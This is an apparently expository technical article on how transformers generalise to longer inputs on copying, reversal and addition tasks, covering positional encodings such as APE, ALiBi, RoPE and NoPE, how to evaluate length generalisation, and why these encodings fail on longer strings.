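# Length generalisation on copying tasks and the role of positional encodings

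## The copying task and how a transformer represents position

Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any in a model's training data. Researchers study it mostly in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, and mostly on small artificial tasks such as repeating a string, writing it backwards, or adding two numbers digit by digit. Each task follows a simple rule that does not change with length. Yet a transformer that makes no mistakes up to its training length, the length of the longest input in its training data, often fails on inputs not much longer than that. How badly it fails depends largely on its positional encoding, the component that supplies information about each token's position or the distance between tokens.

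### Copying, reversal and addition

Copying, reverse copying and arithmetic are the usual test tasks in this field, as *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) notes. Here is a small instance of each, with the sign > marking where the question ends and the answer begins:

- copying: `a c d b > a c d b`
- reversal: `a c d b > b d c a`
- addition: `5 4 + 3 7 > 9 1`

The format differs between studies. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, used bare symbols much like these. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, put the question in words, so that a request to compute `5 3 7 2 6 + 1 9 1 7` has the answer `5 5 6 4 3`. The spaces make each digit a separate symbol.

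In copying, symbol k of the answer is symbol k of the question. In reversal of a string of length L, it is symbol L + 1 − k of the question. Addition needs the digits of the same place value from both numbers, and it also needs the carry, which makes the order of writing important. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the leading 1 depends on the units column, so a model that writes the answer from left to right has to work out the whole chain of carries before its first digit. Zhou and colleagues therefore also trained models to write the answer backwards. For 54 + 37, the reversed answer is `1 9`. The model adds 4 and 7 to get 11, writes 1 and carries 1, then adds 5, 3 and the carry to get 9. Each step needs only the current column and what the model has just written.

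Most copying studies add a few special symbols. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) place a start marker before the string and a copy marker after it, and their formal definition of an error covers only the first L output symbols. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) also require an end marker immediately after the last copied symbol. This makes the task stricter, because a model can copy every symbol correctly and still keep generating past the end of the string.

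### Tokens, prediction and one attention head

A transformer processes symbols called tokens. In the experiments above, a token is usually one letter or one digit, but commercial language models often merge several characters into one token. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such models on strings of 0s and 1s in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*. When a model's tokeniser tended to merge neighbouring digits, they replaced 0 and 1 with 000 and 111.

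A language model takes a list of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program appends the most probable token to the list, runs the model again, and repeats this until the end marker appears. Training uses the same prediction, but computes it at all positions of a training string at once. The prediction at position t must not depend on the tokens after t, which contain the answer, so a causal mask blocks every connection from a position to a later one. Almost every model in the literature on copying is a decoder-only transformer, which means it has this mask and a single stack of layers.

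Information passes between positions through attention heads. The transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers, for every token. A head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. At position t it compares the query of t with the keys of all positions i up to t, turns the results into weights, and returns the weighted average of the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, define the steps as follows, where d is the number of entries in a query or key:

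```
score(t, i)  = (q_t · k_i) / √d
weight(t, i) = exp(score(t, i)) / sum of exp(score(t, j)) over all j ≤ t
output(t)    = sum of weight(t, i) × v_i over all i ≤ t
```

The dot product q · k multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. The second line, the softmax function, makes all weights positive, makes them sum to one, and exaggerates differences between scores, so a token whose score is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight. The causal mask amounts to setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

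Suppose the tokens so far are a, b and c, and the head's query at c is (0, 8, 2, 0). Since d = 4, the head divides the dot products by 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.017 |
| b | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.936 |
| c | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.047 |

If the value of each token encodes its letter, the head picks b in the sense that its output is about 94% "b", which the later parts of the network can read as the next token. Doubling the query would double the scores and push the weight of b above 99%. A real transformer runs many heads in parallel in each layer, then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately, and stacks several such layers.

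If we swap the first two tokens, so that the input is b a c, the keys and scores stay the same and the head returns the same output. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes self-attention as an operation on sets. Any sensitivity to order has to come from something other than self-attention.

### The standard encodings

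Nearly all positional encodings can be written as a change in the attention score, and Kazemnejad and colleagues present them that way. It helps to think of the score as a content term, which depends on what the two tokens are, plus a position term, which depends on where they are. Han, Chai and Wang (2026) build their simplified model on this sum in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, but real encodings often mix the two terms. The formulas below omit the division by √d.

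Absolute positional encoding, or APE, starts from a position ID, the number that a token receives according to its place: 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each ID i has a vector p_i, which the network adds to the token's own vector e_i before the first layer:

```
h_i = e_i + p_i
```

The model then computes queries and keys from the sum, so the attention score expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. A head can therefore learn to favour a certain position, a certain letter, or a certain letter in a certain position.

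In learned APE the vectors p_i are parameters like any others, and training adjusts them. The weakness is plain. If no training input reached position 51, then p_51 either does not exist or still has its random starting value. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, accordingly leave learned vectors out of their tests of longer inputs. Sinusoidal APE avoids the gap by computing the vectors from a formula. Writing D for the length of the token vector, entries 2j and 2j + 1 of p_i are

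```
p_i[2j]     = sin(i / 10000^(2j/D))
p_i[2j + 1] = cos(i / 10000^(2j/D))
```

Each pair of entries behaves like the hand of a clock. The fastest hand goes round once in about six tokens and the slowest once in roughly 60,000, and together they give each position its own reading. Moving k tokens along turns each hand by a fixed angle, whatever the starting position, so a linear map takes p_i to p_(i+k). Vaswani and colleagues hoped that this would let heads attend by relative position and perhaps help the model handle sequences longer than it saw in training. Press and colleagues found that, on ordinary English text, it helped only up to a few dozen tokens beyond the training length.

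Relative encodings drop the position IDs from the score and use only the distance t − i. The simplest is the bias in T5, the language model of Raffel and colleagues:

```
score(t, i) = q_t · k_i + b[bucket(t − i)]
```

Here b is a list of 32 learned numbers per head, one for each bucket of distances. The buckets cover wider ranges as the distance grows, up to 128, and all distances beyond that share one bucket. A distance of 5,000 therefore has a trained bias even if no training text was that long, but a single layer cannot distinguish it from a distance of 200. Raffel and colleagues point out that later layers can recover some sensitivity to larger distances by combining local information from earlier layers.

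ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, is the proposal of Press and colleagues. It has nothing to learn at all:

```
score(t, i) = q_t · k_i − m (t − i)
```

The slope m is fixed and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. Heads with large slopes attend mostly to the last few tokens, while heads with small slopes can attend over longer distances. In the worked example above, a slope of 1/2 lowers the score of a by 1 and that of b by 0.5. The weight of b falls from 0.936 to 0.915, and that of c, the nearest token, rises from 0.047 to 0.075. Swapping a and b lowers the weight of b further, to 0.858. The weights now depend on the order of the tokens, and ALiBi's penalty always favours more recent ones.

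Rotary encoding, or RoPE, comes from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, and according to Wen and colleagues most of the leading language models use it. It adds nothing to the score. It rotates the query and the key before the comparison, each by an angle proportional to its position. For vectors with two entries, with R(α) standing for a rotation by the angle α,

```
score(t, i) = (R(tθ) q_t) · (R(iθ) k_i) = q_t · R((i − t)θ) k_i
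```

The second equality holds because turning both vectors by the same angle does not change their dot product, so the score depends only on the difference between the two rotations. If θ = 30° and the query and key are both (1, 0), the rotations at positions 5 and 3 are 150° and 90°. The vectors are then 60° apart, and the score is cos 60° = 0.5. The score is also 0.5 at positions 105 and 103. RoPE splits longer vectors into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by its own angle, usually 10000^(−2j/d) radians per token for pair j, counting from zero. RoPE has many variants, such as YaRN, which rescales the rotations for long inputs. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) includes YaRN among the nine encodings it compares.

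*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) shows how much the choice between absolute and relative encodings can matter. Two-layer models were trained on sequences of length at most 16 to output, at every position, the token three places back. At length 48, the RoPE model still got every token right, while the accuracy of the model with learned APE fell to 37%. The APE model stayed accurate at the positions it had trained on, which make up a third of the longer input, and dropped to chance on the rest. However, this task is especially well suited to a relative encoding because the distance to the required token is always three, whereas in copying the distance grows with the length of the string.

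The remaining case is NoPE, a decoder-only transformer with no explicit positional encoding, whose score is just q_t · k_i. By the argument about swapped tokens, a single head reading from the last position cannot detect token order. But the causal mask lets each position attend to a different number of tokens, and a network can use this to work out the position. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove this with a construction in which all tokens have the same key, so a head at position t spreads its attention evenly, with weight 1/t on each token. The start marker has a value of 1 and every other token has a value of 0, so the head outputs 1/t, from which the next part of the network can recover t.

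The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found evidence that training does produce something similar. They trained a small separate classifier to predict a token's position from the vectors inside a NoPE model. In the first layer it did no better than chance. By the middle layers it did about as well as on a model with learned APE, although its predictions became less precise later in the sequence. They suspect that the model gets this information by counting tokens through the mask, and a second experiment is consistent with that. Models without the mask, which fill in hidden words using text on both sides, reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of about 4 with any of three encodings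 and 147 with none.

### Two ways to copy

A model that copies has to find the right source token at every step, with or without an explicit positional encoding. Wen and colleagues describe two natural ways to do this. In position matching, the model works out the index of the next token and fetches the source token with that index. In content matching, it takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the source, and writes the token that follows.

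Both are easy to carry out by hand. Let the source be a c d b, with a c already written. Position matching counts two letters done, goes to the third letter of the source and finds d. Content matching takes the last letter written, c, finds c in the source, and reads off its successor, again d. After the final b, position matching finds no fifth letter and stops; content matching finds that b is followed by the end of the string and stops too. On distinct letters the methods agree at every step, and nothing in the output reveals which of them produced it. (The first letter needs a small rule of its own under content matching, since the copy is still empty.)

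Now suppose the source is a b a b and a b has been copied. Position matching works as before. Two letters are done, so the next is the third, a. Content matching looks for the last letter written, b, and finds it in two places in the source. The b in second place is followed by a, but the b in fourth place ends the string, so content matching cannot determine whether to continue or stop. Comparing the last two letters does not help, because a b also occurs twice. Comparing the last three is enough at the end of the copy, where b a b matches only one place in the source. But a b a b a b contains b a b twice, and for a comparison of any fixed length, a long enough string of this kind is ambiguous in the same way.

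In the string a b a b, the only ambiguity is when to stop. In a b a c, the ambiguity is which letter comes next, since b follows the first a and c follows the second, but comparing two letters is enough to resolve it. Guo and colleagues isolate the stopping problem by using a source made up of a single repeated letter. Every next letter is then obvious, and only some sort of count can show when to write the end marker. From here on, "repeated strings" means strings in which the same short stretches occur several times, making content matching ambiguous.

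Content matching does not require knowing the string's length, and transformers learn it readily through circuits known as induction heads. Position matching is correct for every string, but it must span the offset, which is the number of tokens between the position where the model predicts and the source token it needs. In the format with a start marker and a copy marker, the offset equals the string's length, so it is 4 for a b a b and 400 for a string of 400 letters.

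### Why copying makes a good probe

Language models copy text whenever they quote a document or carry a number from their working into the final answer. Copying is also a useful test because there is one right answer, longer strings require no new knowledge, and the experimenter can generate as many strings as needed and control exactly which lengths occur in training. If a model is perfect up to length 50 and wrong at 100, this suggests that it learned something other than the rule. Jelassi and colleagues test on longer strings because this helps to distinguish a model that has learned the "correct" copy operation from one that can copy only the sizes it trained on. Wen and colleagues draw a similar inference about commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose accuracy fell as the strings grew. They suggest that such models may have only an "ad-hoc copy rule" for certain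 lengths.

A model with learned APE can fail at position 51 because it has no trained vector there, so the failure is weak evidence about the rest of what it learned. Zhou and colleagues expect some decline with length even in a model that has found roughly the right procedure, since training is noisy and computers round numbers. A sudden collapse just past the training length is therefore better evidence of a length-bound solution than a gradual decline. Success can also mislead, since a model that relies on content matching may copy long random strings correctly, because long stretches of random letters rarely recur, and then fail on a much shorter string of a's and b's.

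A model trained on strings up to length 50 that copies every kind of string perfectly at length 500 may have learned a rule that does not depend on length, or one that works beyond the training lengths but fails at 5,000. A longer test alone cannot distinguish the two, because every test has a maximum length.

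## Setting up the test: lengths, strings and scoring

Measuring the length up to which a model copies correctly involves several choices, most of which can change whether a result counts as a success or a failure.

### Which lengths to train on

If every training string had the same length, say 50, the offset would always be 50, and a head that looks 50 tokens back would copy every training string correctly but fail at every other length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a task where the model receives two numbers and has to count from the first to the second. Their models did not generalise at all when all training sequences had the same length, but a model trained on lengths drawn uniformly from 1 to 50 counted almost perfectly at length 100. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sample lengths uniformly, as do Jelassi and colleagues.

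Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, worked out mathematically why the spread matters, using a task smaller than copying. A trigger token occurs twice in a sequence, and after the second occurrence the model must output the token that followed the first. In the training data, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. With four fillers in each gap, the answer is at position 6 and the second trigger at position 11. The model can therefore fit the data perfectly either by finding the earlier trigger and outputting the token after it, or by outputting the token at the halfway position. Only the first rule still works when the two gaps differ.

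They prove that the choice between these rules depends on a quantity they call the max-sum ratio. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, then

```
R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ, divided by the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all ℓ
```

Training produces the content rule when R is low enough and the positional shortcut when R is high. A single gap length gives R = 1, gaps spread evenly over 1 to 10 give 0.34, and gaps over 1 to 100 give 0.19. Gaps over 11 to 20 give an even lower value, 0.14, because the formula gives short sequences more weight. The proof covers a one-layer model after a single training step on each weight matrix, so we shouldn't expect the exact threshold to carry over to a full transformer. It does suggest that a wide range of lengths can still be a poor training set if very short strings dominate it. Position is the misleading cue in this task, but content matching fails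 when copying repeated strings, so varied lengths alone do not guarantee that a model learns the right rule for copying.

How the training program fills the model's context, the stretch of tokens it processes at once, affects which positions the model sees in training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues pack several independent examples into each context and shift them all by the same random amount. Learned APE then has a trained vector for every position in the context, including those that a single short example would never reach. Jelassi and colleagues also pack examples, with strings of at most 50 letters in a context of 420 tokens. A string of 208 letters, its copy and three markers take 419 tokens, so only tests on strings longer than about 208 letters use positions not seen in training. A failure at length 100 can therefore have a different cause from one at length 500.

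### How far to test

Kazemnejad and colleagues train on lengths up to 20 and test on lengths up to 40. They draw test lengths uniformly as well, so half of the test set has lengths that occurred in training. A model that is perfect up to 20 and always wrong after that would score 50% overall, so they plot accuracy separately for each length.

Later work goes much further. Jelassi and colleagues train on lengths up to 50 and test on lengths up to 1,000. Wen and colleagues report perfect copying at up to 1,000 times the training length for a one-layer model whose positional encoding arranges text in rows and columns. The ranges are shorter on addition tasks. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, went from 40 digits to 100, a ratio of 2.5, and put the best earlier ratio at 1.5. A ratio is hard to interpret without the training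 length, because 1.1 means one extra digit for a model trained on 10 digits and 100 extra tokens for one trained on 1,000.

The number of test strings at each length matters too. Wen and colleagues gave commercial models 50 strings per length interval. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 50 strings is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. With 1,000 strings per length, as Zhou, Alon and colleagues used, that figure falls to 0.3%.

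### Which strings to copy

Strings of distinct symbols are the easiest case for content matching. In tests by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, models trained on lengths up to 40 copied such strings perfectly at length 50 but failed on strings with only two symbols. Requiring distinct symbols also limits the test, since no string can be longer than the alphabet.

Random letters are nearly as easy to copy. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a random string of L symbols, drawn from an alphabet of D symbols, contains a repeated stretch of n symbols with probability below L²/Dⁿ. For 1,000 letters from an alphabet of 26 and stretches of five, the bound is about 8%. A model that compares only the last five letters could therefore copy more than 90% of these strings. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are only 32 possible stretches of five, so every string of 37 or more symbols must repeat one.

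Wen and colleagues generate binary strings in three ways. In the first, both symbols are equally likely. In the second, the program picks a probability from 5% to 95% for each string, so some strings consist almost entirely of one symbol. The third starts with one symbol and repeatedly writes the string so far, a random symbol, and the string so far again. For example, if the string starts as 0 and the random symbols are 1 and then 0, it becomes 010 and then 0100010. The repeated stretches therefore grow with the string.

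In one copying task from Kazemnejad and colleagues, every symbol in the string is identical, so the task tests only counting. They also test copying random tokens and a variant in which the model replaces the input tokens with another token. All of these are called "copy", so a result for "copying" is hard to interpret unless the study describes its strings.

Addition has the same problem. A carry passes through a column only when its two digits sum to 9, which happens in one random column out of ten, so random sums almost never contain long chains of carries. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that models that wrote the answer in the usual order, with extra tokens marking which digits correspond, generalised to longer sums of random numbers. The same method did not generalise at all on sums built to have the longest possible chain.

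### Whether the end marker counts

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, which predates most of the current work on copying, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) separated producing the right symbols from stopping in the right place. They trained transformers on outputs up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones, first in the normal way and then with the end-of-sequence (EOS) marker forbidden and the output cut at the correct length. One of their tasks was SCAN, a dataset of artificial commands such as "walk left twice", which a model translates into a list of actions.

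With training outputs of up to 36 actions, the median score over five runs was 0% when the model's own end marker set the output length and 100% when the correct length was forced. The models could produce the right actions but stopped in the wrong place. Training without an end marker helped further at most cut-offs. With training outputs of up to 27 actions, for example, it raised the score under forced length from 74% to 88%. In older recurrent networks, Newman and colleagues found signs that learning to predict the end made the network track its position in a way that failed beyond the training length. They found no consistent gain from omitting the marker in German–English translation. A model trained without an end marker also cannot be used on its own, because something else must determine when it stops.

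For copying, this leaves at least three scoring rules. Take the source a b a b:

| Output | Symbols and end marker | First four symbols only | End marker forbidden, length forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b a b, then end | correct | correct | correct |
| a b a b a b, then end | wrong | correct | correct |
| a b, then end | wrong | wrong | may be correct |

The middle rule, which Jelassi and colleagues use, penalises a model for stopping early but not for continuing after a correct copy. If the string is one symbol repeated, forcing the output length leaves nothing to test, because the length is all the model has to get right. Reporting both the strict score and the forced-length score is useful because the difference between them shows how much of the failure comes from stopping at the wrong point.

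### Exact match and the correct prefix

Exact-match accuracy counts a string as correct only if every token is. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, a string of L tokens is right with probability p to the power L:

| Accuracy per token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
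| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A model with 99.9% accuracy per token at every length copies 95% of 50-token strings correctly, but only 37% of 1,000-token strings. A falling curve is therefore weak evidence of a length problem until it has been compared with this baseline. The longest reliable length also depends on the accuracy threshold. For this model, it is 105 tokens at a 90% threshold and 692 at 50%.

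Real errors are not always independent. Suppose a model gets half the tokens wrong in one string out of 500 and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy per token is again 99.9%, but its exact match is 99.8% at any length. In 100-digit addition, Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that over 90% of the errors in wrong answers were single-digit mistakes, excluding two runs that failed almost completely, which suggests occasional slips rather than a failure to follow the addition procedure.

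Per-token scores also depend on whether the model continues from its own output, mistakes included (free generation), or is given the correct prefix before every prediction (teacher forcing). Suppose a model skips one letter early in a string of 100 and copies the rest correctly. In free generation, every later letter is one place off, so a position-by-position comparison marks nearly all of them wrong. With teacher forcing, the same model might score 99%.

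Teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the correct prefix, gives the same exact-match score as free generation, provided that the model always outputs its most probable token and both methods score the same tokens. If every prediction under teacher forcing is right, free generation produces the correct string. Otherwise, free generation still has a correct prefix when it reaches the first wrong prediction, so it makes the same mistake.

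### Which runs to report

A number called the seed determines the random initial weights and the random order of the training examples. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. All ten were perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the data had a similar effect, and accuracy also fluctuated during training. The main result, over 98% on 100-digit sums, comes from the best of the ten models.

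Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated this kind of experiment with hundreds of seeds, training on sums of up to 35 digits and testing on sums of 40. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. To check that exact match was not creating the split, they replaced it with a continuous measure, the model's loss (prediction error) on the worst token of each answer given the correct prefix, and still found two clusters.

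When runs fall into two clusters, the choice of summary statistic can decide the result. If one run in five succeeds, the best of ten runs will show a success 89% of the time, and the median of five only 6% of the time. The mean would be around 20%, an accuracy that perhaps no single run has. Reporting the best run is reasonable if the question is whether an architecture can generalise at all, but someone choosing a method to train once needs the share of runs that succeed. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues show all 20 runs along with their median for addition, which serves both purposes. The error bars of Jelassi and colleagues come from ten batches of test strings, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

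### Unseen positions and unseen distances

A longer string puts tokens at new positions and also increases the distance from each copied token to its source. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros change only the distance. Their context holds 256 tokens in both training and testing. One marker follows the ten tokens to be copied, and after some random filler, a second marker shows where the copy begins. The delay is the number of tokens from the first marker to the second, and the offset is the delay plus ten. Training uses delays from 15 to 25, and the tests use one fixed delay at a time, up to 120. In a second version of the task, the model copies only the even numbers among the ten tokens.

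Nevermann and Gros compared RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE in eight-layer models. All three did well at the trained delays. Outside that range RoPE did worst and NoPE best, which agrees with the ranking that Kazemnejad and colleagues found for longer inputs. This result does not fit well with the explanation that RoPE fails only because long inputs produce unfamiliar rotations. Training on a full context of 256 tokens already covers all the rotations that the test needs, but not copying across them. Nevermann and Gros suspect that the difficulty is in working out how far back the earlier marker is.

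They also varied the range of training delays, from 0–5 up to 0–50. Models trained on wider ranges succeeded at longer unseen delays, but total accuracy outside the range grew more slowly than total accuracy inside it. They also trained models on both versions of the task at once, with different delays for each. When the two ranges were adjacent, this mostly hurt RoPE, while NoPE and ALiBi improved at delays moderately outside their training range. When the ranges were far apart, NoPE and ALiBi lost accuracy even at delays they had trained on, but RoPE did not.

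Several of the choices above affect how to read this ranking. Nevermann and Gros score each token with the correct prefix supplied, and the copy always has ten tokens, so the test does not measure compounding errors or whether the model stops at the right point. They report the best of five runs, chosen by accuracy over all tested delays, including the unseen ones, though they say the runs differ little. The filler and source tokens are random, so content matching could find many copied tokens at any delay. NoPE's advantage also depends on model size. In much narrower models, NoPE struggled to learn the task even at the trained delays, while RoPE and ALiBi were more stable.

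### What a report should state

- The training length, the distribution of lengths below it, and whether training packs or shifts the context.
- Every test length, with the number of strings and the accuracy at each.
- The alphabet and the way of generating strings, for training and for testing.
- Whether the end marker counts, and the score with the length forced.
- Exact match or accuracy per token, and for the latter, whether the model sees the correct prefix.
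- The number of seeds, the score of each run, and the rule for choosing a run or a stopping point in training.
- The threshold behind any longest reliable length.

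## Why standard encodings break on longer strings

An attention head that copies by position has to attend at exactly the offset between the current position and the token being copied, and that offset changes with the length of the string in a way that depends on the task.

### The offsets for copying, reversal and addition

Put a start token at position 0, the n source tokens at positions 1 to n, a separator at position n + 1, and the output after it. Once the model has written k tokens, the last token in its context is at position n + 1 + k, and the model predicts the next one from there. In copying it needs source token k + 1, and in reversal it needs source token n − k:

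```
copying:   (n + 1 + k) − (k + 1) = n
reversal:  (n + 1 + k) − (n − k) = 2k + 1
```

For addition, let both numbers have N digits, with a plus sign between them, and let the model write the answer from the units upwards. The first number is at positions 1 to N, the second at N + 2 to 2N + 1, and the separator at 2N + 2. With k digits written, the model needs the digits at positions N − k and 2N + 1 − k:

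```
first number:   (2N + 2 + k) − (N − k)      = N + 2 + 2k
second number:  (2N + 2 + k) − (2N + 1 − k) = 2k + 1
```

Here are the offsets for strings, or numbers, of length 5 and 8:

| Tokens written (k) | Copying, n = 5 | Copying, n = 8 | First number, N = 5 | First number, N = 8 | Reversal and second number, either length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
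| 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 16 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | – | 8 | – | 20 | 11 |
| 6 | – | 8 | – | 22 | 13 |
| 7 | – | 8 | – | 24 | 15 |

Suppose the maximum training length is 5. Copying has used offsets 1 to 5 in training, but a string of length 8 needs an offset of 8 at every step, which is new. Reversing that string uses five familiar offsets, then three new ones (11, 13 and 15). Adding two eight-digit numbers uses eight offsets into the first number, of which only 10 and 12 occurred in training, both in four-digit sums. The carry also requires the digits of the previous column, which adds offsets of N + 1 + 2k and 2k.

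Absolute positions do not make copying any simpler. From position 10, a model copying a string of length 5 needs source token 5, but a model copying a string of length 8 needs source token 2. The model therefore cannot find the source token from the position of the last token alone, or by looking back a fixed distance. It has to work out the string length n, or something equivalent to it, from the markers. *Distance generalization in transformers* describes one way to do this, in which the model finds the earlier marker, determines how many tokens it has already copied, and counts from the marker to the source token.

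### Learned and sinusoidal position vectors

Learned APE fails most directly, because longer strings use positions whose vectors were never trained. With an end marker, strings of length 5 or less use positions 0 to 11, and a string of length 8 uses positions 0 to 17. A model trained only on the shorter strings therefore predicts the longer string's output from untrained positions, starting with the fourth output token.

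These vectors keep their random starting values or, as *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* points out, fade towards zero if training includes weight decay (which steadily shrinks all parameters). In its experiments, one-layer models trained to fetch a token at a fixed distance got about 7% right beyond the training length, compared with 5% for guessing. Their attention heads kept attending to some fixed position inside the trained range. Reusing the last trained vector, interpolating between trained vectors and rescaling the position IDs all left accuracy at chance. Training on randomised position IDs, which a later section covers, avoids the problem because every vector then gets some training.

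Sinusoidal APE defines a vector for every position, but the vectors for positions beyond the training length are new to the model. Over training positions 0 to 11, the fastest-rotating component completes almost two turns, so its angle at position 15 is close to angles seen in training. A component that rotates 0.01 radians per token covers only about 6° in training and reaches almost 10° at position 17. Each new vector is therefore an unfamiliar combination of angles, some of them outside the training range.

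Han and colleagues show that, for any fixed offset, an attention head can use sinusoidal vectors to find the right position in strings of any length, even those longer than the slowest sinusoid's period. The head gives each sinusoid a score that peaks at the required distance. Because the sinusoids have unrelated frequencies, their peaks all coincide only at that distance. However, training may not find such a head, and the offset in copying is not fixed.

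### RoPE

With RoPE, the score between two tokens at distance m is a sum of waves, one for each pair of entries:

```
score(m) = sum over j of  r_j × cos(m θ_j − ψ_j)
```

Here θ_j is the rotation speed of pair j, and the amplitude r_j and starting phase ψ_j come from the query and key before rotation. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes the score in similar terms, where the content of the tokens sets the amplitudes and the distance between them shifts the phases. To attend to the token c positions back, a head needs ψ_j = c θ_j in every pair, so that all the waves peak at m = c.

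Suppose a head has two pairs, turning 1 and 0.1 radians per token, with equal amplitudes and phases set for a distance of 5. Its score is 2 at distance 5, −0.03 at distance 8 and 1.79 at distance 11, where the score is high again because the fast pair has almost completed a full turn. On the string a b c d e f g h, the model starts writing from position 9, so this head fetches the token at position 4 and the copy begins with d instead of a. More pairs reduce such near-repeats but don't remove them. For the 64-entry heads in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, the highest score at least four tokens from the peak is still about 67–79% of the peak score.

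A head can attend at more than one distance because the query can change the phases. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* describes an experiment in which a special token indicated whether to attend one or three places back, and a single RoPE head learned to do both. A deeper model could copy in a similar way if its early layers wrote the string's length into the query. But each length needs its own set of phases, with one phase per pair. Training on lengths 1 to 50 uses 50 such sets, and length 51 requires one that the early layers have never had to produce.

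This also helps to explain why RoPE did badly in *Distance generalization in transformers* even though the test involved no new rotations. In the worked case, some tokens are 8 apart even when no string is longer than 5. But 8 is never the right distance for copying those strings, so training may well have taught the head to avoid it.

Longer inputs have a further effect, which weakens even a head that looks in the right place. The softmax divides its weight among all the tokens in the context, so each added token takes a little from the correct one. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* fits the weight on the correct token, at input length L, by the formula

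```
weight = 1 / (a + c (L − 1))
```

For RoPE heads that attend three tokens back, the fitted values are a = 1.00 and c = 0.0096. These give a weight of 0.87 at length 16 and 0.69 at length 48. If the same formula held at length 1,000, the weight would be 0.09. The answer can still be right if no other letter receives more total weight, but the margin shrinks. This loss is gradual, unlike the failure caused by an untrained position vector, which begins at the first new position.

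### ALiBi, T5 and NoPE

ALiBi's penalty grows linearly with distance, so position alone always gives the highest score to the token the model is predicting from. Han and colleagues prove more generally that if position scores rise or fall linearly, their single highest point is at one end of the context, whatever the model's weights. In copying, the source token is nearly always somewhere between the two ends.

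With an offset of 400 and a slope of 1/2, the source token starts 200 points behind the nearest one, far too much for content to make up in most heads. With the smallest slope, 1/256, the penalty is only about 1.6 points, but the scores of neighbouring source tokens then differ by just 0.004 points, so the head can hardly distinguish the right letter from the ones beside it.

Trained models fit this picture with one exception. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, a one-layer ALiBi model fetched the token one place back with about 97% accuracy at three times the training length, but was only 11–13% accurate at two places back. Position alone does not allow a head to do either task, but a trained head can use content to lower a token's score with itself, which leaves its neighbour with the highest score. Han and colleagues' own one-head ALiBi models reached only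 18% on the same one-place task, so training does not always produce this solution.

The T5 bias can give extra attention weight to any single distance that has its own bucket. Distant tokens share a bucket, and their combined attention weight reduces the target's. At length 48, a simplified T5 bias had fallen to 44% accuracy on a task where RoPE stayed at 100%.

The positional signal that NoPE can recover through the causal mask weakens as strings get longer. In the construction described earlier, a head outputs 1/t at position t. The outputs at positions 10 and 11 differ by 0.009, while those at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by 0.000001. A network that has learned to separate the first pair may not be precise enough to separate the second.

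### What a single head can carry over to longer strings

These failures follow a pattern. Han and colleagues derive it from a stripped-down model: one attention head whose scores depend only on positions. Each position i has a feature vector φ(i), fixed by the encoding, and the head has a weight matrix W:

```
score(t, i) = φ(t) · W φ(i)
```

A task specifies the correct source position for each position t. Han and colleagues first choose W so that the correct source gets the highest score at every position up to a training length of 20, as far as the encoding allows. This is a small optimisation problem that involves no strings and no trained transformer. Then they keep W and compute the scores for a longer input. They call this step the transfer operator. If Φ is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the first L positions, it is

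```
T_L(W) = Φ W Φᵀ
```

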